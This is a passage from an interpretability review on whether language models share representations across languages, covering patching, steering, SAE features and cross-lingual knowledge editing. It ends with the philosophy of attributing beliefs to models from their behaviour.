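| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch at the last token changes the language of the answer but not the concept it expresses, so the model determines the language before the concept at that token.

The model could still use a separate procedure for each language pair, for example by choosing Italian first and then running a procedure specific to translating German into Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for one concept across prompts in five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). They put the average in place of the French word's activation in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If every language had its own version of the concept, the average would mix the five versions and the model couldn't translate it.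 Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than when they used an activation from a single language.

The same thing happened in several other models, including Aya 23, a model designed to be multilingual. The models could also define a concept from the averaged activation about as well as from an ordinary prompt.

This is strong evidence against completely separate routes, but each language could still have a large part of its own. Suppose the activation for a concept is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a language-specific part of length 2, with the specific parts of different languages at right angles to each other. The activations from any two languages would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. Averaging the activations from five languages would leave the shared part at 1 but shrink the specific part to 2/√5, or about 0.9. The average would be easier to translate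 because so much of each original activation was specific to one language.

The concepts were also very simple. Dumas and colleagues did not test words with no close equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### Does English have a special role?

Schut and colleagues argue that models choose their main words in a space close to English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether each word's English equivalent appeared in earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the grammatical words "le" and "du" did not. In general, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, grammatical words rarely did.

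For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya was trained on the widest range of languages and Gemma on the narrowest, which suggests that training on more languages reduces the role of English. But this doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, and Schut and colleagues suggest model size may matter too.

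The percentages are open to the same objection as the "flower" result, since a neutral concept may be easiest to read as an English word. The steering experiments in the same study avoid this problem. Schut and colleagues used sentences in each language to make vectors for topics such as animals, then added the vectors to the models' activations while the models wrote. English vectors were generally the most effective at making the target word appear, even when the model was writing in another language and the alternative was a vector made from that language. If the space were fully neutral, the source language should make little difference.

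Wu and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. They steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with the vector difference between "Good" and "Bad", or between the equivalent words in the text's own language. The English words worked about as well as the native ones. Both results are evidence against separate routes for each language, because a vector from one language changed what the model wrote in another.

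Another possible explanation for the advantage that Schut and colleagues found for English is that the model has seen far more English, so English sentences give a more accurate estimate of a direction that all languages share. Researchers could test this by making the vectors for other languages from many more sentences and checking whether the gap closes.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tried to find out when English enters the process. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the prompt that produced the good translation into the prompt that produced the bad one. To test whether the sentence's content mattered, they repeated this with activations from a different sentence.

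In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, three changes happened at different depths:

- At layers 15–16, patches from prompts that asked for English switched the output to English. Activations from the wrong sentence did this just as well as those from the right one.
- At layer 17, the content began to transfer. On a reading test with four options per question, activations from the same question in a language the model handled better raised accuracy to 71%, compared with 22% one layer earlier. Activations from other questions never raised it much above the 25% expected from guessing.
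- At about layers 22–24, patches could switch the output to languages other than English, though less reliably. They changed Khmer to Chinese in 44% of cases, but Norwegian to Swedish in only 12%.

Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models start from English by default, then determine the content, and only then the final language.

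The first of these changes doesn't establish an English default on its own, because the donor prompts had all asked for English. The stronger evidence is that other languages transferred much later. But Dumas and colleagues could switch the output from Chinese to Italian at layers 12–16 of 32, before the concept was in place, so other languages don't always come late. The results may differ because Dumas and colleagues measured single words, while Qian and Scherrer measured whole sentences. When a model writes a sentence, it can attend to the original prompt and recover the requested language, which might undo an early patch. The order of language and content may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite work by Fierro and colleagues that found the content came before the language when models recalled facts.

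Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with SAE features. Intervening with full activations made 76–97% of Gemma's outputs English. Adding the features for English, removing those for the original language, or doing both left the figure at 0–5%, the same as without intervention. A search for shared SAE features could therefore miss signals that the model uses.

### Grammar and negation

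The concepts so far have mostly been nouns, which are easy to match between languages, but grammar varies more. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find grammatical features shared by languages of very different types. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, report that the earlier study found only weak sharing for negation and did not test whether the negation features affected the output.

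Nguyen and colleagues ran that test on six models. English puts "not" after the verb "to be", French wraps "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese puts a particle before the verb. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They calculated a steering direction from 150 pairs in each language and applied it while the model translated other sentences. They counted a translation as a success only if it gained or lost its negation, stayed in the requested language, made sense and kept the rest of its content.

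A direction derived from English sentences could also control negation in French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences. Depending on the model and language, it added negation in 48–100% of cases and removed it in 77–99%. Random directions almost never worked. The directions from different languages were similar but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82.

The directions affected more than the word "not". In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence using a word such as "unwilling" instead of "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by changing "We are unwilling to participate" to "We want to participate".

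A single SAE feature was often enough to add or remove negation. In Gemma-3-4B, one feature at layer 4 did this at least 91% of the time in all four languages. The feature was chosen using only English sentences, but it also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The best feature in Llama-3.1-8B was less general and removed negation from only 57% of Vietnamese sentences.

These results suggest that models can share some grammatical information across languages well before the middle layers where English words become readable. But the researchers chose the features that controlled negation best, so the results don't show that most features are shared. They cite another 2026 study which found that most SAE features were active in several languages but did not have the same effect in each.

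Translation may also favour sharing, because the model must carry meaning from one language to another. Answering a French question in French creates less need for a common representation. The reading test and the steering of ordinary text suggest that sharing isn't limited to translation, but they covered only multiple-choice answers, topics and sentiment.

### One language in two scripts

Some of the similarity between languages could come from their spelling. English and French share many words, such as "animal", and a model may split them into the same tokens. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) avoided this by using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Switching alphabets changes the tokens completely while keeping the same words and meaning.

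Karne compared which SAE features were active at the last token of 30 sentences in five Gemma models. The measure was the number of features active in both versions, divided by the number active in at least one:

| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in the two scripts | 0.58 |
| Sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
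| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

If each sentence activated 100 features, an overlap of 0.58 would mean the two versions shared about 73 of them, compared with about 44 for unrelated sentences. The result for paraphrases makes it less likely that the overlap arose merely because the models had seen the same sentence in both scripts during training.

Between the smallest model (270 million parameters) and the largest (27 billion), the overlap rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence in different scripts and fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences. Larger models therefore seem to distinguish a change of meaning from a change of script more clearly.

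This shows that common tokens aren't necessary for shared features, but it is weaker evidence about different languages. Serbian's two scripts match almost letter for letter, so a model could learn to convert between them without learning anything that applies to both Serbian and English. Karne averaged the main results over early, middle and late layers, so they don't show where the sharing is greatest. Karne also did not test whether the shared features affect the output.

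### Directions for individual languages

A model that shares concepts across languages must still represent which language it is using. In the simplest version of a neutral space, the activation for "fleur" would be the sum of a flower part and a French part, and changing one would not affect the other. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked how separate the language parts are. They studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the unembeddings of translated words to get a direction from one language to the other.

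Ordinary angles between these directions could be misleading, because some parts of the space vary much more than others. Marinov and colleagues therefore replaced the usual dot product of two directions a and b with

aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ measures how the unembeddings vary together across the vocabulary. Under this measure, most directions that had no language in common were nearly at right angles. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. Text in French and Spanish, for instance, also differed along the direction from Italian to Portuguese.

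Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that chance alone would produce many near-right angles in such a high-dimensional space, so the exceptions are more informative than the general pattern. The exceptions suggest that an intervention meant for one language could affect its relatives. Adding the directions to the models shifted the scores of words in different languages but gave only limited control over the language of the generated text.

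The study covered only embeddings and unembeddings, not the middle layers. A model has to separate French words from Spanish ones at the output whether it reached them through language-neutral concepts, through English or by separate routes, so we can't use these directions to determine which of the three accounts is right.

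## Does the same answer in two languages show a shared representation?

A model that names Salzburg as Mozart's birthplace in both English and Russian may have stored the fact once, in a form it uses for both languages. Or it may have learned the fact separately from English and Russian pages and stored two copies. Because the answers would be the same in either case, researchers can edit the model to change its answer in one language and check whether its answer in the other changes too.

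### Editing a fact in one language

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with knowledge editing, a family of methods for changing one fact in a model's weights. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, and tested four 7-billion-parameter models. For each language, they chose 500 facts that a model knew, changed each to a wrong but plausible answer (say, Paris instead of Salzburg), and then asked about it in every language. They counted a fact as shared with another language only if the model gave the same wrong answer in that language.

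| Model | Average number of languages in which the model knew a fact | Average number of languages in which an edit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.77 | 1.96 |
| BLOOM | 2.57 | 1.53 |
| Llama 2 | 2.55 | 1.58 |
| Qwen | 1.91 | 1.54 |

The last column includes the language of the edit, so an edit reached only about 0.5 to 1 other language on average. The gap between shared knowledge and edit transfer was widest for languages with different scripts. When BLOOM knew a fact in one language, it also knew it in a language with another script 36% of the time, but edits carried over in only 8.4% of cases. Ifergan and colleagues found much more sharing between languages with the same script, where the corresponding figures for Mistral were 54.7% and 37.6%.

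The models' answers matched more often between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages, but edits carried over more often among the Cyrillic languages. Ranking pairs of languages by how often their answers agreed would therefore have been wrong about which pairs share more of their representations.

Ifergan and colleagues suspect that the grouping by script comes from the way models split text into tokens. "Paris" is the same word in English and French, so an edit made in English could change the French answer just by making that word more likely after Mozart's name. Some of the sharing within a script may therefore be sharing of words rather than facts. But a difference in script doesn't always prevent sharing, since the Gemma models Karne studied used many of the same features for Serbian in both its alphabets.

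The test can also miss a shared representation. If an edit changes the model's Russian answer from "Salzburg" to "Moscow" instead of "Paris", it counts as a failure to carry over. An edit may also fail when the question is reworded in the same language, so a failure in Russian doesn't necessarily mean that Russian has its own copy of the fact. Three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, but all three changed the middle layers. They could all have missed connections between languages elsewhere in the model, as Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge.

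### Why an edit may not carry over

Two of the three methods treat the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The prompt produces a vector k, called the key, and Wk is the value that the MLP adds to the residual stream. One of these methods, ROME, makes the smallest change to W that adds a chosen vector r₁ to the value for the English key k₁. In another language the key is a different vector, k₂, and the same edit adds only αr₁, where

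α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

and C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. If the two keys are identical, α is 1 and the full change carries over. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured α for English edits in Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer.

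Matching keys aren't enough if the other language needs a different change. Suppose r₁ is (1, 0), but producing the new answer in Hindi takes r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). An edit made in English can only add multiples of (1, 0), so it can't supply the 0.8 component. Verma and colleagues found that this missing component was the main obstacle. When they trained the model to represent the languages more similarly, α rose substantially, but the edits carried over only somewhat better. Part of the missing component may come from the answer being a different word in Hindi and have little to do with the fact.

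They also used a looser criterion, which counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. With the editing method AlphaEdit, edits made in English to one set of facts succeeded in 97% of cases when tested in English, 90% in German, and 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The German result is clear evidence of transfer. The other three are harder to interpret, because a model with no preference between the two answers after the edit would score 50%.

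*CLM-Bench (2026)* found that edits in Chinese and English have largely independent effects. Its conclusion that models store knowledge from different languages in separate subspaces goes further than this evidence. Verma and colleagues point out that the layer an edit changes may not be where the model stores the fact, and they cite evidence that representations of a fact's subject and relation largely transfer between languages. When an edit in one language doesn't carry over to another, this suggests that the two languages don't both rely on what the edit changed. They could still share earlier steps, such as working out who Mozart is. This would fit with experiments by Dumas and colleagues, in which a model could translate a concept from a representation averaged over several languages.

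### Correct solutions in six languages

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, studied reasoning instead of facts. They gave five models 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202.

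They then trained SAEs on the activations from these solutions. Each SAE described an activation with up to 128 features, and they counted how many of these were active in both languages at the same distance from the end of the solution. Every final answer was correct, yet the overlap ranged from 4–6% in a Llama model to 87–96% in a Gemma model. By this measure, models can give the same answer in two languages while sharing almost none or almost all of their active features.

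Two languages might activate the same feature but use it differently. Bogdanov and Huang therefore tested whether the shared features were interchangeable:

1. Take an activation from one solution, for example in German, and the activation at the same distance from the end of the French solution.
2. Use the SAE to find the features that are active in both.
3. Give these features the strengths they had in French, but leave the rest of the German activation unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to capture.
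4. Let the model continue, and measure the KL divergence between its original and altered predictions at the end of the solution. Divide this by the number of features swapped.

A low score means that a swap disrupts the model little. Almost any small change might score low, so the researchers compared the swap with two controls. One used strengths from a different problem, and the other shuffled the strengths among the features. Both should disrupt the model more than strengths from the same problem in another language, and they did in 25 of 28 comparisons. At one of Llama's middle layers, the scores were 0.0144 for the same problem, 0.0206 for a different problem and 0.0164 for shuffled strengths. So even the eight or so features that two languages shared at that layer seem to carry some information about the problem.

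They also compared each solution with itself, but this control always gives zero. A better baseline would compare two different solutions to the same problem in the same language.

Gemma failed the control that used a different problem, scoring 0.0088 with the same problem and 0.0081 with a different one. About 90% of its features overlapped whether or not the problem was the same, so this overlap is poor evidence that Gemma solves a particular problem in the same way in each language. The swaps also changed Gemma's most likely next token in 18–63% of cases, depending on the layer.

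The overlap itself may be partly an artefact. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on rescaled activations but used unscaled ones for the swaps. If a few values in Gemma's activations are very large, they could switch on the same features for nearly any text. When the researchers repeated the test with rescaled activations, the one Gemma layer they tried produced no valid swaps.

### Does more similar geometry make features interchangeable?

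Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second SAE for each layer, with an added penalty that pushed it to give similar descriptions of activations from the same problem in different languages. CKA between languages rose at nearly every layer, but the swaps became less disruptive at only half of them. This suggests that similar geometry isn't enough to make features interchangeable.

| Model | Features in common, first SAE | Layers where the second SAE made swaps less disruptive |
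|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

CKA increased most in Llama, by up to 0.67, but the model's features became more interchangeable at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, CKA rose by 0.25–0.41, but the swaps became more disruptive at every layer.

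Even the Qwen results may be less favourable than they look. The second SAE rebuilt the activations less accurately, with errors up to about four times as large in the layers the researchers list. The swap changes only what the SAE captures, so a less accurate SAE may disrupt the model less just because less of the activation is changed.

Using the second SAE also changed the measured amount of sharing, even though the model was the same. At the last layer tested in Phi, the overlap rose from 16% to 39%. Figures such as 5% or 90% therefore depend on both the model and the SAE. Rescaling the activations also reversed which SAE did better at three of six layers, all three of them in Llama or Phi.

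The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the final test for Llama used only about nine problems. Bogdanov and Huang examined some of the most consistently shared features and found that most marked the end of the solution, for example by responding to the full stop after the final number. Others responded to phrases that introduce the answer or to the start of a reasoning step. The clearest examples of sharing therefore involved the layout of a solution more than the arithmetic.

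### Features that recur but have little effect

A feature can also be active in many languages without contributing much to the output. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied features that might make a model start translating. It extended a method by Xinwei Wu and colleagues, who had tested it only with English instructions and English source text. The new study used four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. In two of these settings, neither the source nor the target text was in English.

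In each setting, the researchers looked for SAE features that were often strongly active at certain points in the prompt, such as just before the text to be translated. They kept those whose removal shifted the model's activations in a consistent direction. Twenty-two features in Gemma 2 passed both tests in all four settings. The number was also 22 in Gemma 3, but this is a coincidence, since Gemma 3 has different weights and SAEs.

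They then doubled each feature's strength or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. If a feature starts translation, doubling it should raise the score and setting it to zero should lower the score. Only one feature in each model clearly had both effects, and they tested those two in 23 settings covering six languages.

| | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
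| Score without intervention | 52–69 | 56–78 |
| Change when doubled | +1.0 to +7.5 | −0.4 to +2.5 |
| Change when removed | −8.9 to −0.5 | −5.0 to 0.0 |

The Gemma 2 feature had the expected effect in every setting. The Gemma 3 feature did too, except when translating from Arabic to English with Arabic instructions, though a few of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3 gained less because it was already a better translator.

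These features seem to control whether the model translates at all, not which words it uses. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 to translate English into Chinese, 36% of its outputs weren't recognisable as Chinese. Doubling the feature reduced this to 22%, while removing it raised it to 53%. Doubling it had no consistent effect on summaries or on picking out names, so it doesn't seem to improve multilingual performance in general. This is good evidence of a shared instruction to translate, but it doesn't show that the model represents the text's meaning in the same way in both languages.

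Most of the other 21 features in each model had small or inconsistent effects. One Gemma 3 feature made translations worse both when doubled and when removed, which suggests that translation depends on keeping it at roughly its normal strength. The contrast between one feature and the rest is less sharp in Gemma 3, where six others improved translations when doubled and worsened them when removed in all four original settings, though most of these changes were under one point. Nguyen and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, so several weak features could still matter together.

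This doesn't conflict with the negation feature from the previous section, because there the researchers selected features by their effect, whereas here they selected features by recurrence and then tested their effect. Some features do work across languages, but finding the same feature active in several languages is not a reliable way to identify them.

### What a second language does to English

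If a model kept its languages completely apart, learning Chinese would leave its representation of English unchanged. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tests this with 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters and the same architecture and tokenizer. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages.

The researchers first rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared 1,000 different English terms along 50 contrasts, such as white to red. For example, the position of "wedding dress" on that contrast is the dot product of its activation with the unit vector from "white" to "red". The disagreement between two models is the average absolute difference in these positions. English-only models with different random seeds also disagree, so the researchers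 subtracted their average disagreement.

The bilingual models differed from the English-only models by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons, which covered eight languages and four ways of matching the training. The differences appeared at the first saved checkpoint and lasted until the end of training. They were largest in the middle layers, where other studies have found that languages have the most in common.

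But the effect was small. In the comparison with the tightest control on English data, where both models saw the same amount of English from different documents, the median excess was 0.18 over a baseline of 2.26, or about 8%. The baseline's standard deviation between pairs of English-only runs was also 0.18. The researchers trained only one model for each bilingual condition, and the comparisons shared the same few baseline runs, so 32 positive results are weaker evidence than 32 independent ones would be.

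In that comparison, the bilingual models also trained for twice as many steps in total. When Mukherjee and colleagues matched total training instead, the bilingual models saw only half as much English. They found a difference both times, but extra training could explain the first and less exposure to English could explain the second. They could separate the effect of a second language from that of extra training by training some English models for the same number of additional steps on something else, such as computer code.

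Common physical words, including body parts, shifted at least as much as terms for customs and values, so the result isn't specific to culture. It also doesn't prove that the languages share concepts, because they might instead compete for the same weights. The researchers didn't test whether the models' English answers changed. If they didn't, this would be another case of matching outputs with somewhat different representations, but within a single language.

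### When is a consistent answer good evidence of sharing?

These studies show that consistent answers do not always imply a shared representation, but each also found that one language influenced another to some extent, or that some features worked in both. The editing results suggest how much the strength of the inference can vary. If an edit carries over only when the model already knew the fact in both languages, then the share of matching answers that pass the editing test is 23% (8.4/36) for BLOOM across scripts and 69% (37.6/54.7) for Mistral within a script. These figures come from different models and are subject to the test's errors, so they are only a rough guide.

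A model could have learned Mozart's birthplace separately in each language, so giving the same answer in both doesn't by itself show a shared representation. But if a fact appears in the training text only in English and the model can still state it in Russian, some information must have crossed between the languages. An edit creates this situation artificially by introducing the wrong answer in only one language. Ordinary facts could provide a similar test if researchers could search the training text to check where the model might have learned them.

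The clearest causal evidence of sharing between languages concerns widely used operations, such as negating a sentence or starting a translation. Individual facts carried over much less often, especially when the scripts differed. This comparison at most suggests that sharing depends on the kind of content, because the studies used different models and methods, and a failed edit doesn't show that nothing is shared.

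*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry (2026)* proposes that a model is more likely to align an entity across languages when the entity's relationships to other things leave only one possible counterpart. The proposal is based on models that learned two languages with no vocabulary in common. For example, if two towns are each described only as "a town near Salzburg", nothing in the text determines which Russian name belongs to which English one. But if the text also says that one town has a castle and the other a lake, the names can be matched in only one way. If this is right, edits to a model's facts about well-connected subjects should carry over to other languages more often than edits about obscure ones, even when the model answers correctly about both in every language.

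## Can a representation be attributed from behaviour alone?

The editing and patching tests require access to a model's weights or activations, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models. Some philosophers hold that we don't need this access to attribute a belief. On their view, called interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them.

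### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity helps us predict how an object will move, although we could not find it by cutting the object open. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern of this kind is real when some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item.

His example is a picture of 900 dots in black and white stripes. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, then ten white, and so on" is much shorter, even if we also have to list a few dots that are the wrong colour. It takes about 10 bits to name one dot out of 900, so nine wrong dots would add only 90 bits. With enough wrong dots, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description saves nothing.

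We predict people's behaviour in a similar way. If Anna believes it will rain, we can expect her to take an umbrella, cancel a picnic and refuse a bet on sunshine, without a separate rule for each. Dennett argues that such predictions succeed because behaviour has a pattern we can exploit. He contrasts this with the view, which he associates with Jerry Fodor, that the pattern must be a pattern of structures in the brain.

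By this standard, a model calling time a river is weak evidence that it has a belief about time. If the description "it represents time as flowing" predicts only that answer, it is no shorter than "it says time is a river". The description is useful only if it also predicts the model's answers to other questions.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be werewolves in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with unknown results. For each case, they asked 16 separate questions. Three asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in sets of three that an agent who simply maximises the expected payoff would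 treat alike, for example:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

They then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of "yes" is

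logit P(yes | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z))

and β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions like this the test would be empty, because a sufficiently flexible formula could encode any behaviour in one number. Suppose a model switches from "no" to "yes" at z = 0.2, with β = 2 and α = 2.77. It would then recommend screening 16% of the time at z = 0.1 and 88% of the time at z = 0.4.

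To test the fit, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60–90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

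When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the areas and tested it on the third, it still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation for the best models. The same was true when they held back one way of framing the decisions. An arbitrary summary of past answers would be unlikely to generalise like this. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability also had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

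This is good evidence that a single degree of belief usefully describes what the best models do, but much weaker evidence about how they do it. A short program that calculates a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure, then compares it with a threshold, could pass the same kind of test. An interpretationist could accept that the program has a very simple belief, but few people would conclude that it works like GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models in the study.

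The degree of belief may not be a stored state either. The prompts asked the model to write out its reasoning before it answered, so it could have estimated the probability afresh each time and then applied the rule. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about the same case and give five probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning came before them, so part of what z measures seems to arise in the model's written reasoning.

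Smolin and Wilder fitted each model separately, so their results don't show that two models share beliefs. Comparing two models' values of z for the same patients would be easy, but a high correlation could just mean that both models had read the patients' records competently.

### Turning choices into coordinates

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also used outputs to reconstruct a whole space of concepts. The researchers presented models with three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected about 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which saw photographs, and compared them with the same number of human choices. The sample covered 0.44% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets of the 1,854 objects.

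The third object matters because it sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an earlier study of people's choices, gives the example of tomato and milk. They go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine.

To turn choices into coordinates, Du and colleagues gave every object a list of non-negative numbers and assumed that

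P(i and j go together) = exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

where x_i is the list for object i. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they predict the observed choices, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. Suppose training ended with just two dimensions, which we might label food and drink:

| | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
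| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

For tomato, milk and table, tomato and milk have a dot product of 2 and the other two pairs have 0, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 79%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a dot product of 4 and the other two pairs have 2, so the tomato is now the odd one out, again with a probability of 79%.

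Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match an earlier study of people, and tested them on choices they had held back from training:

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated maximum, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

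Most dimensions were easy to label, for example as related to animals, food or vehicles. Dimensions derived from random vectors made no sense, so the method doesn't produce meaningful labels from just any input. ChatGPT-3.5 lacked dimensions for colour and shape, probably because it was trained only on text.

Du and colleagues also examined whether the models contain anything like these coordinates, which they could do only for open models. For 48 objects, they compared the similarities implied by a model's choices with the similarities between its internal vectors. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, so one set of similarities accounted for only about 30% and 14% of the variation in the other. Du and colleagues take these results to suggest that choices can be used to probe closed models, but the support is weak because most of the variation remained unexplained.

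The coordinates may still be present despite the low correlations. Du and colleagues took Llama's vectors from its last layer, and an earlier layer might have matched better. They took Qwen's vectors from the part that processes images, although the choices came from the whole model. Qwen's choices resembled people's much more closely than those image vectors did (0.70 against 0.42), perhaps because later parts of the model contribute knowledge about what the objects are for.

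They also compared the coordinates with brain scans of four people who had looked at photographs of everyday scenes. On one measure, Gemini's coordinates matched the scans about 85% as well as the coordinates from human choices did, and ChatGPT's about 60% as well. This suggests the coordinates capture distinctions the brain also makes. But the comparison didn't involve either model's activations, so it can't show that either model uses those distinctions internally.

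A space derived from one task may not describe the same model's behaviour on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived spaces from odd-one-out choices, ratings of pairs and lists of features. The three spaces agreed well for people but not for language models. Yet the space from a model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 82% of the variation in distances derived from people's feature lists. Someone who had tried only that task would have concluded that the model organised concepts much as people do. Newer models may be more consistent, as the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study were.

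### The same behaviour from a lookup table

The classic argument against relying on behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued that two systems could be alike in all their actual and possible behaviour but process information differently, and that this difference can decide whether their behaviour is intelligent.

His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. After each remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and gives the next line. It could answer as an intelligent person would without working anything out. A small version for Smolin and Wilder's experiment would be a table of 24,000 entries, one for each question about each case, recording how often a model gave each answer. The table could reproduce the model's scores almost exactly.

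A lookup table covering all possible prompts is physically impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different 20-token prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real model has only billions of weights, so it must exploit patterns. This helps the interpretationist, because success on a wide range of new questions makes a pure lookup table very unlikely. But it doesn't answer Block's main point, because two compact methods can also give the same answers. The Clock and Pizza networks are a real example, if we count their circuits as different methods.

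In his reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. The two philosophers disagree about what intelligence is, but a claim about shared representations needs only Block's more modest premise that behaviour doesn't determine how a system processes information, which Ben-Yami doesn't challenge.

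### What is the state about?

Even if we knew that a model had an internal state corresponding to z, we would still have to establish what the state represented. In the kidney cases, it might represent the chance of kidney disease, poor health in general, or what a doctor would probably write about such a patient. All three would vary together across most patient records. This is the disjunction problem from an earlier section, and we can reduce it with more behavioural tests, such as ones that include patients who are very ill but have healthy kidneys.

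*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that we also need a criterion for what a state represents, and reviews theories that base this on the state's function. In the classic version, a state represents whatever it evolved to help the organism respond to. A frog's visual signal means "fly" because snapping at flies fed the frog's ancestors, even if the frog sometimes snaps at pellets.

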